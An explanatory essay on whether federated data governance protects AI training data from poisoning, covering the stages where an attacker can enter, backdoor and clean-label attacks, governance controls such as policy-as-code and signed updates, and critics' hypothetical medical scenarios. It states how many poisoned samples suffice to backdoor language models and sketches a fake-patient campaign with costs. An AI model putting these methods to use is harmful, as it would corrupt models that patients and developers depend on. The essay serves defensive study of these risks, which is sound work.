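# Federated data governance as a defence against poisoning of AI training data

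## What federated data governance is, and how training data is poisoned

In federated data governance, several parties each keep control of their own datasets but follow common rules, which they set together and which software partly enforces. Companies use it to coordinate their departments, and hospitals and research institutes use it to work on data that they cannot or do not want to pool. Many of these parties now train machine-learning models on that data. A model learns its behaviour from its training data, so anyone who can change the data can change the model. Deliberately changing a model in this way is called data poisoning. People disagree about whether federated governance makes poisoning harder, makes it easier or hardly affects it, and there is little direct evidence.

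### Who decides what about data

The Data Governance Institute's *Defining Data Governance* describes data governance as a system of "decision rights and accountabilities" that sets out who may do what with which information, when and by what methods. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes it from data management, the daily work of collecting, storing and maintaining data. For example, deciding who may correct a wrong entry is part of governance, while correcting it is part of management.

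Suppose three hospitals train a model to spot pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a radiologist at one of them thinks a scan is mislabelled. Under central governance, the radiologist sends a request to a single data team, which manages the labels for all three hospitals and decides whether to change this one. Under fully decentralised governance, the radiologist's hospital changes the label by its own standard. The other two may never hear of the change, and may define "pneumonia" slightly differently. Under federated governance, the hospital still decides about its own scan, but it follows rules that all three have agreed on what counts as pneumonia, which staff may relabel a scan, and what record each change must leave.

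Angélil and Migon (2026), in *Beyond the Data Mesh Illusion*, observe that central teams tend to receive requests faster than they can handle them, while fully decentralised organisations move quickly at first but end up with fragmented standards, duplicated work and falling trust in shared data. These are practitioners' judgements about speed and consistency, not about attacks, and they rate the models low, medium or high without measuring them. They favour a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central hub runs the catalogue, the rules and the review tools while departments decide what their data means. Other federations have no such hub, and their members share data directly, with only a common catalogue and infrastructure. The word "federated" covers this whole range, so a claim about how federation affects security needs to specify how much the centre can see.

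The best-known formulation of federated data governance comes from Zhamak Dehghani, who introduced the "data mesh" in 2019, according to IEEE's overview *Data mesh*. In a data mesh, business departments, or "domains", own the data they produce and publish it for others to use, instead of handing it to a central data team. In *Data Mesh Principles and Logical Architecture* (2020), Dehghani proposed governing a data mesh through "federated computational governance", in which representatives of the domains and of the shared technical platform jointly sort decisions into those that each domain makes alone and those that apply to everyone.

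In Dehghani's example of a digital media company, the podcast team decides how to structure its data on podcast audiences because it knows that data best. It does not decide how to identify a listener, because the same person also appears in the data on music streams, and nobody could connect the two if each team used its own identifiers. "Computational" means that the platform applies the common rules automatically when a department publishes data or someone queries it. Rules written this way are usually called policy-as-code. *Data Architectures and their Technical Requirements (DATER)* (2026) still lists federated governance as a characteristic of data mesh and adds that domains may keep specific rules of their own.

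Dehghani designed federated governance to make data from different departments fit together, and interoperability is the only purpose the article gives for global decisions. Some of the design choices carry risks if someone attacks the data. Older governance relied on a central group to check datasets and certify the good ones. In Dehghani's model, the federated group defines how to express quality and each domain measures its own, on the grounds that the people who produce data know best what can go wrong with it. That is a good argument about honest mistakes, but it lets a dishonest or hacked department vouch for itself. Dehghani also replaces the old aim of preventing errors with detecting them and recovering automatically. A company can recover from a faulty sales report by running it again, but recovering from a model already trained on bad data is much harder.

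### Where federation occurs

Data mesh is meant for use within a single company, where management has authority over all the departments and can settle disputes. Companies often adopt it more in name than in practice. Angélil and Migon describe companies where the central IT department still builds the data pipelines because the business units have no engineers to do it, so the official owner of a dataset is not the team that handles it.

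Separate organisations, which have no common management, often share data through what computer scientists call a data space. The idea is about 20 years old and began as an alternative to restrictive one-to-one agreements, according to *Navigating the Data Space Landscape* (2025). Members control who can access their data and follow shared technical, operational and legal standards, without merging the data in one location. An organisation can belong to several data spaces at once.

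The remaining setting is the federated learning consortium. In federated learning, each party trains a model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes, called updates, to a server that combines them. Hospitals like it because patient records stay where they are. A consortium also needs legal agreements, ethics approvals, access policies and a process for deciding who owns the finished model. *Development and Design of FLKit* (2026) describes these requirements for health research. Software can handle some of this. In Fed-BioMed, a system for medical federated learning, each site can add, review or withdraw datasets at any time and must approve a training job before it runs, as *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (2025) reports.

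Federations are governed more loosely in practice than these descriptions suggest. In interviews for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), practitioners reported that an "inner circle" of the most capable or most heavily invested members makes the decisions in larger consortia, so rules described as jointly set may be set by a few members. Enforcement is also partial. According to *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), working health federations such as FeTS, which trains models on brain-tumour scans, rely on organisational procedures and not on continuous software checks. Once a participant has its login credentials, such a federation cannot stop it from running computations that the group never approved.

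Federated learning and federated governance can each exist without the other, though the shared adjective often leads people to take federated learning for a form of governance. *FL-APU* (2025) describes the default set-up of federated learning, which is centrally governed because a coordinator decides how training runs and the participants choose only whether to join. Governance is federated but training is central when the departments of a company control their own datasets under joint rules, and a team then copies the published data into one place and trains a model there. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) concludes that federated learning leaves the parties' basic legal rights and duties unchanged.

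This difference matters a lot for poisoning, because a team that trains on copied data can open any suspicious record, while the server in federated learning receives updates but not the records behind them. Most experiments on attacks from within a federation concern federated learning, and their results do not automatically apply to a company that only governs its data in a federated way.

### How data reaches a model, and where an attacker gets in

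Several people or organisations usually handle training data before a model is trained on it. The table lists the stages in the usual order for a large language model. Smaller models, such as an X-ray classifier, often skip pretraining or start from a model that someone else pretrained. The entry points for poisoned data come mainly from NIST (2025), the US standards institute's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a survey written for an Israeli security think tank.

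| Stage | What happens | How an attacker can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Developers gather records from departments, partners or the web | Supply false records as an ordinary source, or buy a lapsed web domain that a published dataset still links to and change its content |
| Labelling | People or software attach the answer that the model should learn | Assign wrong labels, as an annotator or through an outside labelling service |
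| Storage | A team cleans the accepted data and keeps it for training | Edit the stored files, as an intruder or an insider |
| Pretraining | The model learns general patterns from a huge, lightly checked collection | Plant pages where web crawlers will pick them up, or alter the training code |
| Fine-tuning | A smaller, chosen set of examples shapes the model's behaviour | Slip bad examples into the small set, or offer a ready-made starting model that already contains a backdoor |
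| Feedback | Human ratings or contact with users adjust the model further | Give dishonest ratings, or feed misleading input to a system that keeps learning |

The stages are vulnerable in different ways. Pretraining collections are too large for anyone to read. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Fine-tuning sets are small enough to inspect, but each example has more influence, so Hershkovitz considers them easier to steer. Hershkovitz also points out that cleaning the data can help an attacker, because removing duplicates and standardising formats may erase the small irregularities that would have revealed the manipulation. The final test before release offers little protection because developers run it on clean data, on which a well-made poisoned model performs normally.

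In most federations, no member controls every stage from data collection to the finished model. A hospital may collect, label and store its own scans, then fine-tune a model that an outside company pretrained. NIST reports experiments in which backdoors in pretrained models survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training, so a consortium with perfect rules for its own data could still inherit a backdoor from the pretrained model.

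NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, since the attacker needs some control over training, and lists three documented cases. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay less than a day after releasing it on Twitter in 2016, because users had taught it to misbehave. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. Others manipulated VirusTotal, a service that classifies suspicious files. All three systems kept learning from new input after release, which gave the public a way to influence training that most models do not offer. For large language models in actual use, Hershkovitz still called attacks through the training stages largely theoretical in April 2026. Much of the table above therefore lists attacks that researchers have shown in the laboratory or consider plausible.

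### Kinds of poisoning

NIST sorts poisoning attacks mainly by what the attacker wants. An *availability* attack tries to make the model perform too badly overall to be usable. In an early experiment, researchers trained a spam filter on junk mail that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. Developers usually notice such attacks quickly because they lower the accuracy figures that developers already monitor.

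A *targeted* attack changes the model's answer on only a few chosen inputs. In the VirusTotal case, for example, attackers submitted many files that were similar but not identical to one family of ransomware, and the service came to misclassify that family. Targeted attacks are much harder to notice because they hardly change overall accuracy. NIST cites a mathematical result showing that no general defence is possible against a related attack, which affects a whole subgroup of inputs, such as one category of patients.

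A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The first published example, BadNets (2017), was a laboratory demonstration with images. The researchers put a small patch on some training pictures and relabelled them as a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to that class and classified the others correctly. Later experiments on face recognition used sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

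In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker can supply examples but cannot choose their labels. For example, anyone may submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus tools label it. The term describes a limit on the attacker rather than an aim, so a targeted or backdoor attack can also be clean-label. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but a reviewer who checks every label will find nothing wrong. In the X-ray consortium, a joint rule that two radiologists must confirm each diagnosis would catch a hospital that swapped labels, but miss one that altered the images and left the diagnoses correct.

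Tampering is one of several problems that resemble poisoning but call for different remedies. It means changing data without authority after someone has accepted it. The term describes how data is changed, while poisoning describes the purpose, so the two overlap. An intruder who edits stored labels to corrupt a model does both, but a hospital that submits false labels through its own account for the same purpose only poisons the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, makes the same distinction when it asks users of outside data to make sure that the data is sound on arrival and that nobody can corrupt it afterwards.

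In *model poisoning*, the attacker alters the model directly or, in federated learning, the update that a party sends. The attacker does not need to change any training data, so a consortium member with clean data can do it, and inspecting datasets would not reveal it.

*Ordinary error* differs from poisoning only in intent. A tired annotator and a saboteur can assign the same wrong label, so the label alone doesn't show whether the mislabelling was deliberate.

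*Drift* is a change over time in the data that a working model receives, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. The NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual changes in performance point to drift and abrupt ones to an attacker. The rule is weak, because one of the NSA's own examples of drift, a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, would look abrupt. Attackers can also exploit the response to drift. Operators of industrial control systems regularly retrain their attack detectors to keep up with it, and NIST describes how an attacker who imitates the signals of faulty sensors during retraining can teach a detector to ignore a later attack on the system.

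There are three views on how federated governance affects poisoning. The first is that it protects the pipeline, because the people who know the data check it at the source, and shared records, such as the signed ledger of changes that the NSA recommends, keep any single party from altering data unnoticed. The second is that it hides attackers, because nobody sees all the data and an attacker needs to get past only the weakest member. The third is that no form of governance, federated or central, stops poisoned data from a legitimate source, because signatures and provenance records can show who supplied the data and that it has not changed since, but not that it is true.

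## The case that federated governance protects training data

Supporters of federated governance argue that the people closest to data are well placed to spot faults in it. *A Governance Model for IoT Data in Global Manufacturing* (Alagappan, 2026) gives the example of a temperature sensor that changes from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The readings keep arriving on time and in the right format, so an analyst at headquarters may use them for weeks before noticing, while the technician who recalibrated the sensor could explain the jump at once. The governance model therefore makes each plant responsible for correcting faults at the source and reporting those it cannot fix. Supporters expect local knowledge to help against attackers too, because a radiologist who reads one clinic's scans every day is more likely than a distant data team to notice that a batch of labels makes no sense.

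Local knowledge protects the other members only if every member uses it, and some are careless. Flower (2026), a company that makes federated learning software, gives the example of 100 hospitals that must each decide whether a training program is safe to run. If every hospital reviews the program itself, the group does the same work 100 times, and its security depends on the weakest reviewer. If one authority reviews it for everyone, all 100 have to trust that authority. Flower proposes independent reviewers whose approvals everyone can see, with each hospital choosing which reviewers to trust. Flower gives no measurements, and its argument is about programs rather than data, but the same reasoning applies to data. If all members must check labels to a common minimum standard, the model's security no longer depends on how well the most careless hospital chooses to check.

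The remaining argument is that federated governance limits the damage an insider can do. In a central store, an administrator with enough access may be able to alter every hospital's records and the log of changes. If 20 hospitals each keep their own data, an intruder or dishonest employee at one can reach only that hospital's share. If changes to the common rules also need several signatures, no one person can quietly relax them for the whole group. Federated learning weakens this argument, because a single server combines the hospitals' model updates, and whoever controls it can change the model without touching any hospital's data.

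### How software turns a rule into a gate

Common rules protect nobody unless they are enforced. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI*, which the non-profit engineering consortium MLCommons wrote with Intel, NVIDIA, Flower and others in December 2025, sets out one way to enforce them. Organisations currently write their access rules in private formats that outsiders cannot read or check, and the blueprint proposes replacing these with shared policy-as-code templates.

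Its simplest example is a hospital that lets researchers download a dataset once certain named people have signed and the researcher has paid a fee. The hospital writes both conditions into a small program, the policy, and puts the dataset behind a gatekeeping program called a guardian. A download then takes four steps:

1. The researcher collects the evidence, in this case the signatures and a payment receipt.
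2. The researcher sends the evidence to a policy engine, the software that runs the policies. The engine checks that the right people signed, that a trusted payment service issued the receipt for the right amount, and that both documents name the same researcher.
3. The engine issues a capability package, a digital permit that records what its holder may do and who the holder is.
4. The researcher presents the package to the guardian, which checks that the dataset's own policy issued it and then sends the data over a secure channel tied to the identity in the package.

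The permit can also restrict the data to a particular machine. If the hospital wants its data to stay inside trusted hardware (processors that run code in isolation and can prove which code they ran), it requires the researcher to prove that the receiving machine is of that kind. The engine then writes the machine's identity into the package, and the guardian sends the data only to that machine. If the hospital also wants to control the computation, an "operation guardian" fetches the dataset and runs the approved operation itself.

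The guardian does the same thing in both versions. It only has to recognise permits from the right policy, and does not need to deal with signatures, fees or hardware. The hospital can tighten a rule by editing the policy, without reprogramming the guardian. The blueprint presents this separation as its key contribution, mainly because it saves work, but it also has a security benefit. Suppose 20 hospitals agree to stop releasing data to a company whose systems have been insecure. If each hospital had built the rules into its own systems, the change would take 20 separate programming jobs, and an intruder could exploit whichever hospital finished last.

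This protection depends heavily on the policy engine, because anyone who can make it issue false permits can get past every guardian that trusts it. The blueprint acknowledges that a single engine is only as trustworthy as the organisation hosting it. It suggests running the policies inside trusted hardware and recording each decision on a ledger copied across several parties. MLCommons had already built a similar proof of concept with Intel and the University of Notre Dame. In it, a data owner places a dataset inside trusted hardware, and the guardian and the program holding the policy verify each other before anyone can test a model on the data. That project covered testing finished models, not training them, and nobody had yet tried the blueprint's design against an attacker when it was published.

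### What each site can refuse

Federated learning software already lets sites enforce some rules of their own. NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management* explains that each site in NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source system, keeps its own policy files. One file sets what each user may do there. Another, the privacy file, divides the work into scopes, such as a "public" scope for trials on open data and a stricter "private" scope for the site's own records. The software rejects any job that names a scope the site has not defined. A scope can also have filters that screen or alter tasks before they run and results before they leave. NVIDIA's sample policy, for example, applies a filter named BadModelDetector to incoming tasks. But a site without a privacy file has no privacy controls, which brings back the problem of the weakest member unless the group makes the file compulsory.

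FLARE also controls who can join by having a project administrator issue a certificate to every server, site and user. NVIDIA says the threats it considers include poisoning, backdoors and Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many sources. Requiring certificates keeps strangers out, but a hospital that already has one can still send a poisoned update.

In Flower's system, reviewers sign the exact version of a program they approve, and a site's software blocks any program that has no signature from a reviewer the site trusts. Flower released this as a preview feature in May 2026. The server can also check the sites. According to Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes*, it keeps a list of approved sites' public keys, and each site proves its identity with the matching private key.

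Fed-BioMed, the medical system in which each site must approve a job before it runs, gives this decision to clinicians. Under Inria's *SP16-ITEM02*, a development plan for the feature, clinicians can view the training script that a researcher wants to run and approve or refuse it. They may not be able to spot a malicious line in a Python script, so this control depends on the technical help available at the site.

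Apheris, a company that sells similar software, gives data owners finer control. According to Apheris' *Asset Policy overview*, the owner of a dataset names the users who may compute on it, the model and version they may use, and limits on the model's settings, such as the number of passes through the data. Only users with the role of owner can edit a policy, and they can choose to sign it with a private key that never leaves them. If they do, the software at the owner's site checks the signature before each computation, so an intruder who changes the copy on the central server cannot put the altered policy into effect.

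All these controls protect a site from what others do with its data. The conditions in the blueprint's federated learning example have the same purpose. The hospital permits only algorithms it has assessed as safe for privacy, requires at least one other hospital to join, and relies on a third party to check the research purpose. None of these conditions covers whether the hospital's own scans are labelled correctly.

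The group could also use this mechanism to protect its training set, by instructing the guardian to admit a new batch only with a permit. To get one, a hospital would need two radiologists' signatures and a passed quality check. The blueprint does not describe such a policy, though nothing in its architecture prevents one. The difficulty is that software can verify the signatures but not whether the radiologists looked at the scans.

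### Rules for data on its way in

Other parts of data governance do deal with what people contribute. The most common tool is the data contract, which Bitol's *Open Data Contract Standard (ODCS)* (2025) defines as an agreement between the producer of data and its users. The standard has sections for the data's structure and quality, the people responsible and the level of service users can expect. A contract for chest X-rays might require a patient number, a scan date and a diagnosis from a fixed list, and name the person to call when something is wrong.

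In Alagappan's federated design, stewards in each business area, such as quality control, write the contracts. Councils from that area and from the company as a whole review each contract, and engineers then install it at the gateways where plant data enters the company's systems. The gateway checks each message for missing fields, wrong types and readings from machines not in the register. It holds back messages that fail and alerts the steward. Values outside the expected range trigger a warning but still go through. This is sensible in a factory, where an odd reading may be the first sign of a real fault, but it also lets an attacker submit implausible values as long as the format is right. Alagappan has not yet validated the design empirically.

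Many existing contracts cover even less. *MLOps with Microservices* (2025) describes a maritime machine-learning project with a contract at the store where labels arrive, so the teams that train models know what format to expect. A wrong label in the right format still meets that contract. *Formalizing ETLT and ELTL Design Patterns and Proposing Enhanced Variants* (2025) goes further and makes the contract a check that nobody can bypass. In its example from practice, a negative figure for energy consumption reached a company's financial dashboards and delayed its regulatory filings by weeks. A contract would have caught that number because energy consumption cannot be negative, but it would not catch a figure that is 10% too low.

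Someone has to look at the data to catch errors like that. A study of brain scans after tumour surgery, which runs on MLCommons' medical platform MedPerf, requires this. According to MLCommons (2026), software at each hospital outlines the tumour on every scan, and a person at that hospital must approve or correct the outlines before the process can continue. Once all scans are done, a person must give final approval before the software creates the training and test sets. The study's central committee can see each hospital's progress but not the scans. This is a working deployment and the best example here of an admission check that the data owner cannot skip by accident. MLCommons developed the process because earlier studies ran into technical errors and confusion over instructions. It has not reported how many wrong outlines the reviewers caught.

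Other federations are less strict. EUCAIM, a European network for sharing cancer images, requires hospitals to remove patients' identities and register each dataset in a catalogue. EUCAIM's *Data Preparation process* also says members must verify data quality, but its step-by-step instructions mark the quality check as optional, even for the members that integrate most closely. The compulsory steps mainly protect patients and let others find the data, so a hospital could follow them all and still contribute wrong diagnoses.

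Approval by several parties is common, but it mostly covers projects and programs. OpenFL is another open-source system, and its *Run the Federation* describes a setting that makes each site approve an experiment after the director has. The London AI Centre's *FLIP*, a platform for hospital imaging, gives every site a veto over any project. These rules stop one party from running harmful code everywhere, but they do not stop a hospital from relabelling its own scans. The closest equivalent for data is Alagappan's rule that changes to a contract need review, and that anyone making a change that would break other people's systems must coordinate with them. A group could extend this to the records themselves by requiring a second signature whenever someone changes more than a few labels. It could keep the signatures in a tamper-evident ledger of the kind the NSA and its partners recommended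 in May 2025.

If bad data gets through anyway, the group needs a way to recall it. Dolhopolov, Castelltort and Laurent (2024), in *Implementing Federated Governance in Data Mesh Architecture*, describe a data mesh whose platform records lineage, meaning what was done to data on its way to its users. When a dataset changes in a way that breaks things for others, the platform can warn everyone downstream or suspend the products that depend on that dataset. Versioning lets the company restore an earlier state. They built a prototype of such a platform. A recall stops further training on the bad data but does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

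### Checking updates when nobody can see the data

In federated learning, the server cannot apply a data contract to records that never leave the hospital. Two research groups have tried to apply rules to the model updates instead.

In *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), each hospital attaches a cryptographic proof to its update. The hospital first makes a commitment to its dataset, which keeps the data hidden and prevents the hospital from changing it later. It then proves that the updated model's error on that data is below an agreed limit. It also proves that the dataset is as large as claimed, because larger datasets usually get more weight in the combined model. The server must in turn prove that it combined the accepted updates correctly. This partly protects against a dishonest operator, who could still leave an update out of the record before the server combines the rest.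 George and colleagues prove that, if the underlying cryptography is sound, an update that breaks the rules has only a negligible chance of passing.

They tested the rule in a simulation in which 100 participants trained a model to read handwritten digits. In two rounds, 20% of the participants sent a model that always answered "0". After 100 rounds, accuracy was 49.4% with the rule and 33.1% without it. Both figures are low for such an easy task, though each participant used only six images a round. The researchers chose the error limit through repeated experiments and did not compare the rule with simpler statistical defences. They left the cryptography out of the simulation and timed it separately. Producing a proof took about 80 seconds for the simplest policy, and checking it took less than one second.

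The attack was also easy to catch, because a model that always answers "0" makes many errors on any normal dataset. Mislabelled data is harder to catch because the hospital measures the error on its own data, so a model that has learned the wrong labels well will score well against them and pass. George and colleagues say that the proof does not show that the data is genuine, and leave that question to data governance. They suggest that hospitals register their sealed datasets when they join, which would prevent later swaps but not errors present from the start.

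*Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Janardhan, S and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around a checker. Participants report scores for their own updates, such as how equally the model treats men and women, and the checker recalculates them on its own trusted dataset. It then accepts each update, reduces its weight or excludes it. In a simulation, 10 participants trained a model to predict people's incomes from census data, and two of them inflated their scores. Over repeated runs, the checker caught all 250 false reports, while a version that trusted participants' own figures caught none. This is good evidence against letting participants certify their own updates.

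The results are weaker evidence of protection. When two participants sent reversed and enlarged updates, the system cut their average weight by 96%, but the final model was no more accurate than one from plain averaging (84.0% against 84.1%). The attack did little damage to begin with, so the simulation shows that the system can detect an attack but not that it can prevent harm. The system also down-weighted or excluded more than 99% of updates when all ten participants were honest and held similar data, mostly because the ordinary model already exceeded the limit on unequal treatment. A real consortium would probably loosen or switch off such a rule within days.

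The table sets out the main attacks and failures with the control that these designs propose for each.

| Attack or failure | Proposed control | Who acts | Status of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger joins, or one attacker poses as several hospitals | Certificates (NVIDIA) or a list of approved keys (Flower) | The server refuses the connection | Released software |
| Someone circulates a malicious training program | Reviewers' signatures (Flower) or approval by each site (OpenFL) | Each site blocks the program | Released software; Flower's signing in preview in May 2026 |
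| An intruder changes the access rules | Signed policies (Apheris) | The site's software refuses to run the computation | Released software, optional |
| Records arrive incomplete or in the wrong format | Data contract (Alagappan) | The gateway holds them back and alerts the steward | Design without empirical validation |
| Labels or outlines are wrong | Compulsory human review (MLCommons) | The hospital's own reviewer corrects them | Running study, catch rate unpublished |
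| A member sends a harmful update | Proof of low error (George and colleagues) or a central check (Janardhan and colleagues) | The server rejects it or reduces its weight | Theorem and simulations |
| A member misreports its own quality | Recalculation by someone else (Janardhan and colleagues) | The central checker excludes the update | Simulation |
| Bad data comes to light after training | Lineage and suspension (Dolhopolov and colleagues) | The platform warns users, and the owner withdraws the data | Prototype |

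### One mislabelled batch in a group of 20

Suppose 20 hospitals with 10,000 chest X-rays each train a pneumonia detector through federated learning. One of them sends 400 new scans to an outside labelling service. A hundred of the scans show pneumonia, but the service marks 60 of these as "clear". Each control in this hypothetical example comes from one of the systems above.

The data contract is the first control applied to the batch. Every scan has a patient number, a date and a permitted diagnosis, so the software blocks none of them. If the contract also includes an expected share of pneumonia cases, the drop from 25% to 10% produces a warning. Under Alagappan's rules the batch still goes through, and the steward has to notice the warning and act on it.

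The hospital's own review should catch the mistake. If a radiologist must approve every scan, as in the brain-tumour study, someone qualified to recognise the errors will see all 60. The radiologist corrects the labels, and the steward tells the other 19 hospitals in case they use the same service. A hospital that is short of time might check only a random sample of 20 scans, which would contain at least one of the 60 errors about 96% of the time. If the batch had only four wrong labels, the chance of finding any would be less than 20%, so sampling is much more likely to catch a careless labelling service than a careful attacker.

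If the review fails, the group has little chance of noticing. Its committee sees only that the hospital has marked the batch as reviewed. The 60 scans are 0.6% of the hospital's data and 0.03% of the group's, so the hospital's update would hardly stand out, and the error on the hospital's own data would be low. GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* recommends evaluating the combined model on agreed measures in every round and logging the run. These checks would reveal a collapse in accuracy, but probably not an effect this small.

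If a radiologist finds the errors a month later, the hospital can withdraw the batch, as Fed-BioMed allows, and the group's coordinator can use the lineage records to find every training run that included it. The coordinator must then decide whether to suspend the model, retrain it without the batch or keep using it. The hospitals need to have agreed beforehand who has that power, because the hospital that made the mistake may prefer to keep quiet.

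A group-wide rule that scans must be labelled and reviewed by different people protects against one person at the hospital deliberately mislabelling them. The rule fails if the hospital's management is dishonest or an intruder controls its systems, because the attacker then controls the labels, the review and the report to the group. A second reader at another hospital could catch the errors but would need to see the scans, which the hospitals chose federated learning to avoid sharing. Departments of one company that already share their data with each other can arrange a second reading much more easily, so the case for protection is stronger there than in a hospital consortium.

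## The case that federation makes poisoning harder to detect

Critics argue that the privacy that attracts hospitals to federated learning also protects attackers. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes federated learning as more vulnerable to poisoning than central training because participants cannot see each other's data or training. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues develop this argument as it applies to medicine in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026).

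One argument is that federated learning hides who caused a fault. In one scenario, an attacker controls one of 20 to 50 hospitals that jointly train a model to classify tissue samples, and sends updates that make it misclassify rare cancers. Every hospital receives the faulty model, but privacy protections keep them from inspecting each other's data or updates, so they cannot trace the fault. How far this holds depends on the design. Some federations use secure aggregation, cryptography that lets the server see only the sum of the updates, so it cannot tell who sent what. Without it, the server can log each hospital's update, but may be unable to tell a poisoned one from one that reflects unusual patients or a new scanner.

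An attacker in federated learning also does not need plausible labels, since the victim never sees them, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. False labels are more effective than correct ones. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried to make a language model judge any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. With 100 falsely labelled examples in the training data, the model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned Bond, against 55.6% with 100 correctly labelled examples.

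Abtahi and colleagues also stress that many people, such as radiology technicians, laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators, can add records as part of their ordinary work, so they could poison the data without hacking anything. This is a good argument that health care is vulnerable, but a weak one against federation, because the same people supply the data when hospitals pool it.

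Abtahi and colleagues' last argument concerns privacy law. Comparing records across patients and sites is the obvious way to notice a coordinated attack, but HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and GDPR, the EU's data protection law, make institutions reluctant to do it. They describe these as "operational hurdles", not absolute bars. HIPAA permits the use of records for hospital operations under certain conditions, and GDPR allows some processing for legitimate security interests, so a federation that writes security monitoring into its joint rules from the start could probably remove part of the obstacle.

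### Eight scenarios and where their numbers come from

Abtahi and colleagues selected 41 studies published between 2019 and 2025, favouring reproducible attacks with measured results, and used them to devise eight hypothetical attacks on medical AI. They did not attack any system themselves. Abtahi said in an interview for Karolinska Institutet's *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026) that the paper does not suggest such attacks are happening now.

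They rate their confidence in each scenario. "High" would mean direct evidence from health care, but no scenario gets that rating. "Medium" means evidence from similar studies in other fields, and "low" means extrapolation with a lot of uncertainty.

| Target | Attack | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | An insider adds altered scans to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
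| Language model that advises on medication | An insider submits biased feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | An insider submits fake feedback | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Tissue classifier trained by federated learning | One hospital sends poisoned updates | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Models retrained on patient notes | Recruits attend appointments with scripted stories | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
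| Organ allocation system | An insider alters past allocation records | 3–5 years | Low |
| Intensive-care triage system | An insider alters records of past crises | Over 1 year | Low |
| Commercial pretrained medical model | Someone plants a backdoor at the vendor | Over 1 year | Medium |

Only one of the eight involves federated learning. The others would work against a hospital that trains its own model, or against a vendor.

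The researchers acknowledge that the detection times are their own judgement. Nobody has measured how long a hospital takes to discover a poisoned model, so the estimate that federated attacks go undetected for longer than others is an informed guess.

Abtahi and colleagues' claim that one vendor could spread a backdoor to 50 to 200 institutions also comes from a modelled scenario. They base it on a study of backdoors that survive later training and on the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers planted malicious code in software that thousands of organisations used. Neither shows how many hospitals would share one medical model. The scenario threatens hospitals however they govern their data, so it is an argument against relying on a single supplier.

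The most important figure is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model, with a success rate of at least 60%, however large the dataset. This one does come from laboratory experiments, but several of the cited studies give weaker support than the summary suggests:

- **Federated learning.** Abtahi and colleagues list 250 samples from a single malicious participant, with at least 60% success, and credit Wan and colleagues. But the main experiments in that paper involve no federation. The researchers fine-tuned models on one pooled dataset, which had about 5,000 examples in the James Bond tests.
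- **Human feedback.** The summary gives 100 to 250 samples and 60–75% success, and credits Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They found that 212 mislabelled comparisons could mislead the reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers during training. For the backdoor to survive in the finished chatbot, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the data, or roughly 2,100 comparisons, although fewer were enough with longer training or a narrow topic.
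- **Medical images.** The summary gives 100 to 500 samples and cites the 2019 journal version of BadNets. In the original, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, attacked models that recognise handwritten digits and road signs. They reported the poison as a share of the data, and the attack on digits still worked at 10%, which is thousands of images.

Other studies better support the idea that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in language models of very different sizes with 250 documents, though 100 were too few. *SilentCall* (2026), on backdoors in AI agents, also found that the count mattered rather than the share, but no attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded in its 161 training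 runs. The threshold depends on the model and the attack, so 100 to 500 poisoned samples is not a safe general rule for hospitals.

Federated learning can weaken an attack that relies on bad data alone. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) simulated ten participants training a model on pictures of clothing in each round. One participant added up to 1,000 mislabelled copies of a picture to its own data, but this failed to make the shared model misclassify the picture, because the server gave that participant's update only a fraction of the total weight. Altering the update directly and enlarging it was much more effective. The federated scenario in the table uses altered updates, so it fits this evidence better than the 250-sample figure does. Tests of robust aggregation methods, which limit the influence of any one participant,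 can show whether a server can catch such updates.

### Fake patients

The scenario with the least evidence behind it needs no intrusion. Attackers recruit 200 to 500 people to make appointments across a health system over 12 to 18 months, and each tells the doctor a scripted story. People from one demographic group might describe unusual heart symptoms, attribute them to stress and say they began after a change of diet. An AI scribe, software that writes up consultations, enters the story in the patient's record. When the health system later retrains its models on its records, the models may learn to rate such symptoms as less serious in that group.

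Abtahi and colleagues calculate that paying recruits $100 to $400 each would cost $20,000 to $200,000 in total. The staged visits would make up less than 0.1% of the data. Fraud checks might find nothing, because the visits take place and the bills are accurate. Anti-discrimination law and the duty to provide care also make it hard to turn away patients who merely seem suspicious.

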